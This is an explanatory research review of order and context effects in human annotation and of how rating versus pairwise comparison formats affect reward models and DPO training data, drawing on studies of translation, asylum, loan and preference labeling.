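Developers can detect some context effects in labels they already have. If the annotation log records the order in which each rater saw the items, they can check whether a score depends on the one before it. Researchers have done this with ratings of machine translations and with decisions about asylum, loans and job candidates. In some of these records, judgments shift toward the previous one, and in others they shift away from it.

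### Regressing each score on the previous one

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, fitted the equation

Y(i, t) = β₀ + β₁Y(i, t − 1) + β₂G(t) + η.

Here Y(i, t) is the score that rater i gives to the item in position t, G(t) is the item's true quality (in practice, usually an expert's label), and η is random noise. If only the item matters, β₁ is zero. If β₁ is 0.1 on a seven-point scale, a booking rated just after a 6 scores 0.4 points higher than the same booking rated just after a 2, which is assimilation. A negative β₁ means scores move away from the previous one, as they would under contrast. For yes/no labels, a logistic version predicts the odds of a "yes".

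Differences between raters can produce a positive β₁ on their own. Suppose half the raters say yes to 70% of items, the other half say yes to 30%, and order influences none of them. Overall, 58% of the labels that follow a yes are also yes, compared with 42% of those that follow a no, so β₁ is 0.16.

Subtracting each rater's average removes this problem but causes the opposite one in short sessions, because the item before the best one can't also be the best. In a session of n items, any two scores will then correlate at about −1/(n − 1) even if the rater ignores order. This correlation is about −0.01 for 100 items and −0.2 for six. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) instead control for the average of the rater's other decisions, which doesn't push β₁ below zero.

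### Translation scores

The largest dataset that Mathur and colleagues analyzed came from online workers who rated machine translations from Spanish to English. They used a 100-point slider to score how much of the meaning of a reference translation each one kept. The translations came in 12 sets of 100, and at least 15 people rated each set. Quality checks, such as whether a rater scored deliberately damaged translations lower than the originals, sorted the raters into good, moderate and rejected. These are the values of β₁:

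| Raters | Whole session | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

The order effects are all positive, so scores drifted toward the previous score. Among good raters, when the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next was only 0.03 standard deviations higher. This drift also shrank by about two-thirds over the session, perhaps because raters were still learning to use the slider at the start.

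The rejected raters' coefficient was six times as large and didn't shrink. Their previous score may have heavily influenced them, or they may have barely read the responses and put the slider in roughly the same place each time. The regression result is consistent with either explanation.

### Why averaging 15 raters didn't help

Mathur and colleagues found that averaging several raters' scores, the usual remedy for noise, reduced the order effect but did not remove it. They grouped the translations by whether the previous one had scored low, middling or high. With one rater per translation, those that followed a high score averaged 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low score. The gap was 0.14 with five raters, 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with 15.

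The gap persisted because everyone who rated a set saw it in the same order. A score is the sum of the translation's quality, a shift caused by what came before, and the rater's individual error. Averaging the scores of 15 raters shrinks the typical individual error by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. But if all 15 have just read the same terrible translation, their scores shift by similar amounts, and averaging doesn't remove that shift. If each rater had seen a different random order, as Mathur and colleagues recommend, the shifts would have mostly canceled out.

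Chance could also contribute to the gap, since good translations may have happened to follow other good ones in the fixed order. Adding raters would not remove a difference that arose this way, but the significance test (p < 0.001) makes it unlikely that chance explains the whole gap.

The bias matters little when comparing translation systems, because random ordering means each system's translations follow a similar mix of good and bad ones. But the scores of individual translations are still biased, and Mathur and colleagues warn against using them to train automatic metrics. A reward model trained on ratings has the same weakness, because it also learns from the scores of individual outputs.

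### When the raters define true quality

No expert had scored the translations, so Mathur and colleagues measured true quality by the average score from at least 15 good raters. That average includes the bias they were looking for. If a terrible translation lowers everyone's next score by 0.1, the average also falls by 0.1, and the regression attributes the drop to the next translation's quality. The regression can detect the order effect only where raters differ, for example when one of them disliked the previous translation more than the others did.

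The coefficient of 0.030 is therefore probably too low. If scores follow a bell curve, it implies a gap of about 0.07 between translations that follow a top-third score and those that follow a bottom-third score, much smaller than the 0.18 found for single raters. The coefficient could also be too high, because a period of lenient scoring would raise β₁, as it could have in the Chinese essay data.

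Ratings from people who saw the item among different items are a better measure of its quality. Radbruch and Schiprowski, in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, had such ratings for about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 at a consulting company. Each candidate received three independent assessments, so in analyzing one evaluator's rating, they could use the other two ratings as a proxy for the candidate's true quality. The other two evaluators had seen different candidates beforehand, so their errors should not depend on who preceded the candidate in the first evaluator's schedule.

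### The reverse sign in yes/no tasks

Mathur and colleagues found negative coefficients in two tasks that each had two possible labels. In the first, raters judged whether one sentence followed from another. In the second, they judged which of two events happened first. Experts had labeled the same items, so the measure of truth did not come from the raters.

Among raters who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.169 for the first task and −0.567 for the second. If such a rater would choose a label 50% of the time after choosing its opposite, these values imply that the rater would choose it 46% of the time in the first task and 36% in the second after choosing the same label.

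Across all raters, neither coefficient differed significantly from zero. Mathur and colleagues suspected that raters who gave every item the same label were hiding the effect. When the researchers removed these raters, both coefficients became clearly negative. But removing them also biases the result, because someone who has given nine identical labels stays in the data only if the tenth is different. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its exact size.

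In another task, raters scored news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions and also rated how positive or negative they were. Good raters showed no significant order effect. Six other ratings separated one anger score from the next, which may have been enough to keep the first from influencing the second.

### Emotion, subjectivity and hate speech

In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) collected emotion ratings of the same 2,574 speech clips in two orders, because records of one fixed order can't show what would have happened under another. The clips came from monologues on personal topics, such as an embarrassing moment. Some raters heard clips from all the speakers in random order, while others heard each monologue from start to finish. Eight people rated each clip in each order.

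Raters who heard the clips in story order gave slightly more positive ratings, averaging 5.37 instead of 5.26. Their ratings were also closer to the speakers' own. In recordings made outside exam season, their ratings of how excited the speakers felt differed from the speakers' ratings by an average of 1.67 instead of 1.82. But these raters agreed with each other slightly less.

In this case, the earlier clips were useful evidence about the current one. Someone judging one step of an agent's work may likewise need to see the steps before it, and shuffling the steps would remove that information along with any bias. The experiment didn't vary quality, so it provides no evidence about contrast or assimilation between good and bad work.

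A rater may notice the influence of earlier items. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and each annotator saw the texts in a separate random order. In an interview after rescoring 250 of the texts, one annotator recalled starting to look for signs of objectivity after several subjective texts in a row, and probably scoring the next ones as more objective than usual. Gailit and colleagues suggest that context may explain part of the disagreement between annotators, but they did not test this by regressing scores on earlier scores.

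Beck and colleagues (2024) also found order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language. Labeling such language is closer to the safety labeling of AI outputs than judging translations is, because the rater has to decide where an unclear boundary lies.

### Contrast and the gambler's fallacy

The Estonian annotator's account fits a contrast effect, but it also resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random sequence will soon even itself out. After four heads in a row, many people expect tails, although the coin is as likely to land on heads as before. Similarly, a rater who believes that about half of an agent's bookings are good may expect a good one after four bad ones, and so judge the next booking more favorably.

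The gambler's fallacy and contrast both produce a negative β₁, but the first comes from an expectation the rater forms before seeing the next item, and the second from comparing the two items after seeing both. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because telling raters that long runs are normal might correct a false expectation but would not stop a mediocre booking from looking better beside a terrible one.

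Chen and colleagues looked for negative correlations between consecutive decisions in three kinds of professional work. The first dataset contained 150,357 decisions by US asylum judges. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges heard them in the order they were filed. Overall, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The difference rose to 3.3 points when Chen and colleagues excluded judges who granted or denied nearly everything and compared only consecutive cases of the same type on the same day. They estimated that the order of cases reversed 1.6% of the decisions in this group.

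In the loan experiment, Indian loan officers each reviewed six old applications per session, in random order, and the researchers knew which loans had been repaid. Officers who earned the same for approving a good or a bad loan were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one. Among those with moderate approval rates, the difference was 23 points. It fell to about 5 points when pay depended on accuracy. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who had just approved a good loan was more likely to see a bad one next. But nobody told the officers this, and those paid for accuracy, who had the most to gain from working it out, showed the smallest effect.

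Baseball umpires were about 1 percentage point less likely to call a pitch a strike after calling the previous one a strike, even when the pitches crossed the plate in the same place. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones. Expectations and comparisons have little influence on a decision when the evidence is clear.

To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues checked whether the quality of the previous case mattered. If contrast explains the effect, an outstanding loan application should hurt the next one more than a barely acceptable application does. Under the simplest version of the gambler's fallacy, only the previous decision should matter. In the asylum and loan data, the previous case's quality made no difference once they accounted for the previous decision. This favors the gambler's fallacy, but only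 weakly, because their measures of quality were imperfect.

The interview data suggest the opposite. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that a strong candidate lowered the next candidate's scores most on the qualities in which the first had been strong, as one would expect if evaluators were comparing the two. An evaluator who thought a weaker candidate was due would have less reason to mark down one quality more than another.

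Neither result establishes whether the gambler's fallacy or contrast explains the order effect, because we can't tell what a rater expected from their decisions alone. A developer could ask raters to guess the quality of the next item before showing it to them. Raters who commit the gambler's fallacy should guess worse quality after a good item and better quality after a bad one, whereas contrast can occur without those expectations.

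### Diving scores and short sequences

Olympic diving seems well suited to studying quality ratings because the same judges score every dive from 0 to 10. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, analyzed 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Games. Within rounds, each judge's score correlated negatively with the previous one in six of the eight events, at between −0.19 and −0.36, and the correlation was close to zero in the other two. When he combined all the rounds of an event, the correlation was positive, but divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and make more mistakes, so low scores cluster together regardless of the judges.

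Kramer interprets the negative correlations as contrast, but most of the effect could come from the short rounds. Each round had only eight dives, and by the formula above, the correlation for a judge who ignored order would average about −0.14. The average over the eight events was −0.21, only about 0.07 lower. The pairs also dived in the same order in every round. If a strong pair happened to follow a weak one, the same difference in ability would have affected the correlation in every round and for each of the 11 judges.

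### Explanations for the mixed signs

The response scale is the most obvious difference between the translation task and the yes/no tasks. A rater can leave a slider near its last position, whereas a run of identical yes/no labels is easy to notice and may seem suspicious. But the scale can't be the whole explanation, because evaluators in the interviews for study grants used a ten-point scale and their ratings still moved away from the previous candidate's quality.

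The time between items seems to change the size of order effects more than their direction. The asylum effect was about twice as large for cases heard on the same day as for cases heard on consecutive days, and longer breaks between interviews also weakened the previous candidate's influence. Kramer cites similar evidence from essay ratings, where longer intervals may weaken assimilation. This is another reason to expect weaker effects when evaluators spend minutes on each item.

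The effect of similarity is harder to interpret. One theory holds that people look for similarities between items they see as alike, so similar items should produce assimilation. Kramer describes experiments on gymnastics in which scores moved toward the previous gymnast's when the two appeared to have the same nationality and away from it when they did not. In the asylum data, however, the negative effect was three times larger when consecutive applicants came from the same country. In the interviews, candidates of the same gender or field of study also had a stronger negative influence on each other. A shared background may make the previous person a more natural standard of comparison without making the two performances seem similar.

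Low effort appears to strengthen whichever effect is present. The rejected translation raters showed the most assimilation, and loan officers showed a larger negative effect when accuracy didn't affect their pay and when they spent less time on the file. A rater who learns little from the item has to rely on something else, perhaps the previous score or a belief about what should come next.

None of these explanations predicts the sign reliably. The essay raters studied by Zhao and colleagues were trained and used a fine-grained scale, which fits the positive sign in their data. The grant evaluators were also trained and used a fine-grained scale, but their sign was negative. A developer should estimate β₁ from the project's own records before correcting any scores.

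### What a previous-score effect leaves out

Even a precise estimate of β₁ can miss slow adaptation to the quality mix, because β₁ measures the influence of the last item. If a week of mostly poor bookings raises all of a rater's scores by one point, the shift looks like ordinary leniency. Mathur and colleagues subtracted each rater's average to remove differences in leniency, as many developers do, but this would also remove the effect of a mostly poor or mostly good queue. The estimate of β₁ could therefore be zero even if the quality mix shifted scores substantially.

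The translation sets could not have revealed such a shift anyway, because every rater saw nearly the same mix. Each set was designed to contain 70 machine translations, 10 damaged versions, 10 human translations and 10 repeats.

In a typical annotation project, the mix of good and poor answers varies, but the raters or the prompts often change with it, as they did for Meta's Llama models. Controlling for the answer's quality doesn't remove these differences. Randomly assigning raters to queues of mostly poor, mixed or mostly good answers, with some identical items in each queue, would remove them.

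The interviews come closest to this design because candidates were assigned to evaluators almost at random. Candidates received lower ratings when their evaluator's other candidates happened to be better. A one-standard-deviation increase in the average quality of those other candidates lowered a rating about as much as the same increase in the previous candidate's quality. Each effect was roughly a quarter the size of the effect of the candidate's own quality. This is evidence that evaluators contrast a candidate with the whole set as well as with the previous candidate.

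However, the grant program had already selected its candidates from the top students at their schools, and each evaluator saw only twelve of them. The sets of candidates differed by chance, and probably by much less than the outputs of an early and a late version of an AI model. The evaluators could also revise their ratings at the end, and candidates interviewed later influenced the ratings of earlier ones. An annotator who submits each score before seeing the next item cannot go back and revise it, so the effect of a whole queue could be smaller or build up more slowly.

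## What choosing between two answers protects against

A rater who has grown lenient over a week of poor bookings can still tell which of two bookings is better. But choosing between answers doesn't remove every effect of context, and it loses some information that a rating would keep.

### Shifts and stretches

Under the Bradley–Terry model, context that adds the same amount to both answers' values doesn't affect choices, but context that stretches or shrinks the values does. If the context multiplies both values by a and then adds c, the chance of choosing A over B becomes

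σ((a·v_A + c) − (a·v_B + c)) = σ(a(v_A − v_B)),

where v_A and v_B are the original values and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Here is what this means for a booking with a refund warning and one without:

| Effect of the context | Value with warning | Value without | Difference | Chance of choosing the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Adds 1.5 to both | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 73% |
| Doubles both | 4 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
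| Halves both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

Stretching or shrinking the values never changes which booking raters choose more often, so it doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know which is better. But a reward model also learns the size of the difference. It would learn from the doubled values that the warning is worth twice as much, and the policy would then give up more of other qualities to include the warning.

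Range-frequency theory gives a reason to expect stretching. In the earlier example, the ratings of items of quality 50 and 90 were twice as far apart among mostly good items as among mostly poor ones. However, Mellers and Birnbaum's exam study suggested that context changed how judges used the numbers, not what they thought of the students. If the same is true of AI answers, choosing between two answers avoids both the stretch and the shift, because the rater doesn't use numbers.

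The cancellation also helps with yes/no labels. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) points out that each rater has a personal threshold for calling a comment toxic, which doesn't matter when choosing the more toxic of two comments. In a simulation with 512 items and 100 raters, the advantage of comparisons over a majority vote of three labels grew as the thresholds varied more.

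The simulated raters' thresholds varied around the correct value, so voting could average out some of the differences. If a shared context shifted every rater's threshold in the same direction, voting could not average out that shift, so comparisons might help more in that case than the simulation suggests. But each simulated rater had a fixed perception of every item, so the simulation can't show what happens if context changes how toxic a comment seems.

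### What a pair leaves out about quality

Removing c also removes information about the overall level of quality. A rater who prefers an answer that omits a warning to one that invents a train can therefore leave the same record as a rater who prefers a faultless booking to a nearly faultless one.

Some annotation forms recover part of this information. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has one option for two equally good answers and another labeled "Both bad / cannot judge". But that label combines bad answers with items the rater could not assess. Raters also need a decision criterion to call both answers bad, and context can shift that criterion.

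Scores calculated from choices also depend on the set of items. The method that Narimanzadeh and colleagues propose keeps the average score at zero and labels every comment above zero as toxic. If all the comments became milder, the average would still be zero, and the method would still label some of them toxic. A developer who counted an agent's failures this way could miss an improvement even if the raters' standards had not changed.

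Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used ratings to restore the level of quality that choices alone leave out. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, rated 150 Chinese paintings and also chose between them in pairs. The experts agreed more closely on the order when they chose (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they rated (0.697), and the advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. The researchers then placed the order on a five-point scale, using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points.

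This solution brings back some of the original problem because the fixed points depend on ratings. Experts who had all rated the same mostly excellent paintings could agree on scores that were too low. An AI developer could compare fixed points from different weeks only if the raters' standards had stayed the same.

### Preference strength, ties and competing qualities

Many annotation forms also ask how much better the chosen answer is. This brings back a rating scale, but for the difference between two answers instead of a single answer. A rater who has been comparing faultless bookings with bookings on invented trains may call a missing refund warning a slight difference, while one who has seen only near-identical bookings may call it a large one. Range-frequency theory predicts this if people rate differences the way they rate single items.

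Context can also change how often raters call two answers equal. Suppose a rater declares a tie whenever the difference in value is below 1.5. The two bookings in the table differ by 1, so the rater normally calls them a tie. If the context doubles their values, the difference becomes 2 and the rater chooses one. Ties could therefore become rarer even though the answers are no easier to tell apart on their merits.

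Ties contain useful information. In the simulation by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, letting raters declare a moderate number of ties improved accuracy, because each tie pulled two scores together. But standard Bradley–Terry training does not model ties, and Bansal, Dang and Grover removed them before fitting their reward model in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023).

A reward model can therefore score one answer above another where people had no preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained one on majority choices from MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 answer pairs, each compared by four annotators. On new pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of being chosen. Where most annotators had called a tie, the figure was still 66%. Part of the excess over 50% is built into the measure, because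 the higher-scored answer's chance can't be below 50%.

The cancellation also fails when context changes which quality matters most. Suppose answer A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for friendliness, while answer B scores 2 for accuracy and 3 for friendliness. A rater who has just read several invented timetables might give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and friendliness 0.2. A is worth 2.6 and B 2.2, so the rater chooses A 60% of the time. After a run of accurate but rude answers, the weights might be 0.4 and 0.6. A is then worth 1.8 and B 2.6, and the chance of choosing A drops to 31%.

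This reverses the usual choice, which a stretch does not. It could happen with many real pairs, because people often disagree about what matters. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences, not all of them slight, in 39% of MultiPref's pairs. In a sample of these disagreements, different views on how long or detailed an answer should be contributed to 38%, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14%. The study did not test whether the answers annotators had seen earlier influenced what they valued.

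### How reliable close choices are

Any remaining context effect is most likely to change an evaluator's choice when the two answers are close in quality. Such pairs become more common as a model improves, as Meta found with Llama 2, and choices between them are less reliable even without a context effect.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a small test of this. People compared two answers to each of their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

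With so few judgments, the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.17 by a standard test). The test also treats the 75 judgments as independent, but they came from only ten people, so one or two inconsistent participants could have produced much of the gap.

The Bradley–Terry model nevertheless predicts this pattern. If a rater chooses A with probability p each time, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 61% when the answers differ in value by 1 and 79% when they differ by 2. Even a rater whose values never changed would therefore contradict many of their own close choices, so a low repeat rate is not evidence of a context effect.

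Developers can drop the slight preferences, as the researchers did when they tested their reward model, but this discards much of the information about how good answers differ from one another. Collecting more judgments of each close pair would average out random inconsistency, but it would not remove the effect of a change in priorities that all the raters shared.

### Choice blindness and preferences formed during the task

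Raters' choices may also be less firm than the records suggest. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 online participants, who each chose between two AI answers 20 times. After four of those choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one the participant had chosen and asked for a justification. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

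One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

But the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The swap happened after the choice, when participants could no longer see the two answers side by side. In 69 of the 200 cases, the participant didn't report a swap, yet their justification described the answer they had originally chosen. Some people apparently remembered their reasons and either didn't notice or didn't mention that the text had changed.

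Wu also deliberately reversed 30% of the labels used to train reward models. The smaller of two models changed its preference on about 40% of test pairs when the reversed labels belonged to the closest pairs, those with the smallest difference in reward, compared with 23% when they belonged to the clearest pairs. Mistakes on close pairs can therefore seriously harm a reward model, but complete reversal is much harsher than ordinary inconsistency, which makes labels on close pairs less informative without systematically teaching the opposite preference.

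Ghafouri and colleagues use unstable ratings to support their argument about preferences formed on the spot. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which suggests that the annotator had no stable opinion of it. Another annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration came to mind.

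Earlier answers could influence a choice through the same mechanism, because a run of evasive answers might make evaluators think of evasiveness. But this evidence comes from ratings, and the researchers accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than giving an opinion on an abstract question. They also consider some choices usable even when they vary with context. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A.

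The results from Wu and from Ghafouri and colleagues make it plausible that context affects choices. But neither varied the mix of good and poor answers, so the results do not show that seeing mostly poor or mostly good answers affects choices.

### Comparisons and ratings side by side

Several studies have compared the two formats directly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. A language model had written the answers, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. For some tasks the lawyers chose between two answers, and for others they scored each answer against a detailed list of criteria.

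The lawyers' choices favored the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, while their scores favored it 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment compared with 4.7 for scoring. The difference in accuracy is good evidence that choices can reveal differences that a scoring system misses, though the scoring criteria may have been poorly matched to the differences the researchers created.

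Much of the advantage was related to length. The researchers rewrote the lower-quality answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, then had lawyers compare the pairs again. They estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the 17 percentage points by which choices had beaten chance. That leaves about 6 points, compared with 4 for the scores. But the scores may also have benefited from length, and a longer legal answer is sometimes better because it covers more.

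Comparison seems to help most when raters also have to find specific errors. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement for English to German was 0.235 with single translations, 0.359 with side-by-side marking and 0.240 with choices alone. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.218, 0.251 and 0.238.

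Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings and choices for 500 pairs of answers and found that the two agreed only 40.6% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in 14.2% of all pairs the higher-rated answer lost the direct comparison. The mismatched pairs were closer in quality than the matched ones. People often disagreed with each other even when they all compared answers directly, so ordinary inconsistency could explain many of the reversals.

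A reward model can have an advantage when it is tested with the same kind of feedback it was trained on. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, a reward model trained on choices raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, while one trained on ratings raised it to 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the two reward models performed about equally well.

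Comparison can introduce bias by drawing attention to a difference that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that four AI judges had rejected and made them more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of the judges' choices between two answers, but only 9% of the preferences implied by scoring each answer separately. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges called a tie in at most 7.3% of comparisons, but gave the answers identical scores at least 84.6% of the time. People might not show the same gap.

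None of these comparisons of formats shows how a change in the quality mix affects people's choices. The lawyers, for instance, saw one answer at each quality level for every task, so the mix never changed. A limited search found no experiment that randomly varied the quality of earlier pairs and then measured people's choices between later ones. The case that choosing between two answers protects against a changing quality mix therefore rests mainly on the Bradley–Terry algebra and on experiments with other materials.

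A direct test would randomly assign raters to judge 20 pairs of poor answers or 20 pairs of excellent ones, then give everyone the same test pairs. If the context only adds a constant to each answer's perceived value, both groups should make the same choices. If it stretches those values, the groups should usually prefer the same answers but by different margins. If it changes raters' priorities, the groups could prefer different answers when one is more accurate and the other is friendlier.

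## Training results from a model's own answers and from other answers

A language model often improves more when evaluators compare its own answers than when they compare answers from other models. With human raters, the improvement could come from more useful examples or from a shift in the raters' standards. Most of the recent experiments rule out a shift in standards because they used a fixed reward model to pick the better answer in each pair. A reward model that scores answers separately gives an answer the same score however good or bad the rest of the batch is. These experiments can therefore show which training data work best, but they provide little evidence about how people's standards shift.

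### Covering the model's current mistakes

Suppose a rater compares train bookings made by an early version of an agent. In most pairs, one booking is for a real train and the other is for a train the agent invented. Almost no pairs compare a booking that includes a refund warning with one that lacks it. Once the agent stops inventing trains, its most common mistake is leaving out the refund warning, and the old labels contain almost no information about that. Having the rater compare the agent's current bookings would fill that gap, even if the rater's standards never change.

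In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyze how a training step changes the probability of a model's answers. They prove that the step makes an answer more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts, and less likely if it wins fewer. For example, if the model predicts that a booking with a warning will win 60% of its comparisons and it actually wins 75%, the agent will give the warning more often. The step doesn't change the probability of an answer that appears in no comparison.

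In real language models, changing the probability of one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on a single pair of answers, an answer that resembled the chosen one also became more likely. Comparisons of other models' answers can therefore still help train a model, as long as those answers are similar enough to its own.

### Direct preference optimization

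Most of these experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which updates the policy from pairs of answers without training a separate reward model. It minimizes the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the model, usually from before training. The first logarithm is positive if the chosen answer is more likely now than under the frozen copy, and the second is positive if the rejected answer is. The function σ turns the difference into a probability that the chosen answer is preferred, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is large when that probability is low. The number β, often between 0.03 and 0.1, controls how far the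 model has to move from the frozen copy to reduce the loss by a given amount.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the chosen answer becomes twice as likely while the rejected one becomes half as likely, the probability rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss would fall by the same amount if the chosen answer became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. DPO can therefore make both answers less likely, and researchers often see this.

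The standard DPO loss depends on which answer raters chose but not on how highly they rated it. A shift in their standards therefore affects training only if it changes which answer they choose or which pairs the developer keeps.

### Collecting comparisons in rounds

In iterative DPO, the developer trains on one batch of pairs, samples new answers from the updated model, has an evaluator compare them, and trains again. The updated model usually becomes the new frozen copy.

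Kim and colleagues tested two rounds of preference training on Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with eight billion parameters that had been trained to imitate example answers but not yet on preferences. They began with UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 prompts with answers from many models. For the first round, they replaced the chosen answers with the best of several sampled from Tulu, as scored by the Skywork reward model. For the second, they used the best answers from the model trained in the first round.

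The first-round model beat a model trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. The second-round model beat the first-round model in 52.1% and the model trained on the original pairs in 58.6%. The labels came from a fixed reward model, so a change in standards cannot explain the gains. But the new chosen answers were both the model's own and selected for high scores, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

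*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is a rare study in which people supplied the labels. For one version of a summarizing model, people kept comparing new summaries as the model improved. The other version was trained only on comparisons of the original model's summaries. On one dataset, people preferred the first version 71% of the time, and the second often wrote inaccurate summaries. When the task was to continue a text in a particular style, the two methods worked about equally well.

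Either of two causes could explain the 71%. The newer summaries gave the reward model examples of the policy's latest mistakes, but the people labeling them had also been reading better summaries, which may have changed what they preferred. The first cause could account for the whole result, since continuing to collect feedback also won in the simulation by Asghari and colleagues, where the evaluator followed a fixed rule, but this doesn't rule out a change in the people's standards.

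More evidence of this kind is hard to get. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Commercial records would also be hard to interpret. The first weeks of a contract are partly for calibration, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. The instructions therefore change at the same time as the model, and either change could cause a difference between early and late labels.

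### The chosen answer's quality or the gap

It is also unclear whether the chosen answer must be good for a pair to be useful, or only clearly better than the rejected one.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the chosen answer's quality matters most. They also trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, they ranked five answers by Skywork's scores, then built training sets from different combinations. The results below, with 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The model started at 12.7%.

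| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best quality raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer from high to worst quality raised it by only 2.9 points. However, improving the chosen answer also widened the gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

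In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the gap roughly constant and still found that better chosen answers raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the chosen answers identical and widened the gap, the win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The contrast remains after adjusting for the different sizes of the two changes. Each one-point increase in the chosen answers' Skywork score added 2.3 to 4 points to the win rate, while each one-point increase in the gap added less than 1.

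Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue instead that a model can learn from the gap between two answers even if both are worse than its own. They demonstrated this with bold section headings. A three-billion-parameter model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but using DPO to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to turn almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed the original average.

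The effect also appeared with ordinary answers. Geng and colleagues trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from a model with three billion parameters over answers from a model half that size. They always counted the larger model's answer as better, without having an evaluator compare the individual answers. On average over 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched the performance of the standard Tulu 3 model, whose developers had used much larger models to write and judge answers.

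The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The smallest gap that Pan and colleagues tested was still a real gap, so their results don't show that a gap is unnecessary. And Geng and colleagues found that the chosen answers must not be much worse than the starting model's. Above that threshold, they report that the size of the gap matters most, which still conflicts with the small effect that Pan and colleagues found. This may be partly because Geng and colleagues measured the gap by which models wrote the answers, rather than by scoring each answer.

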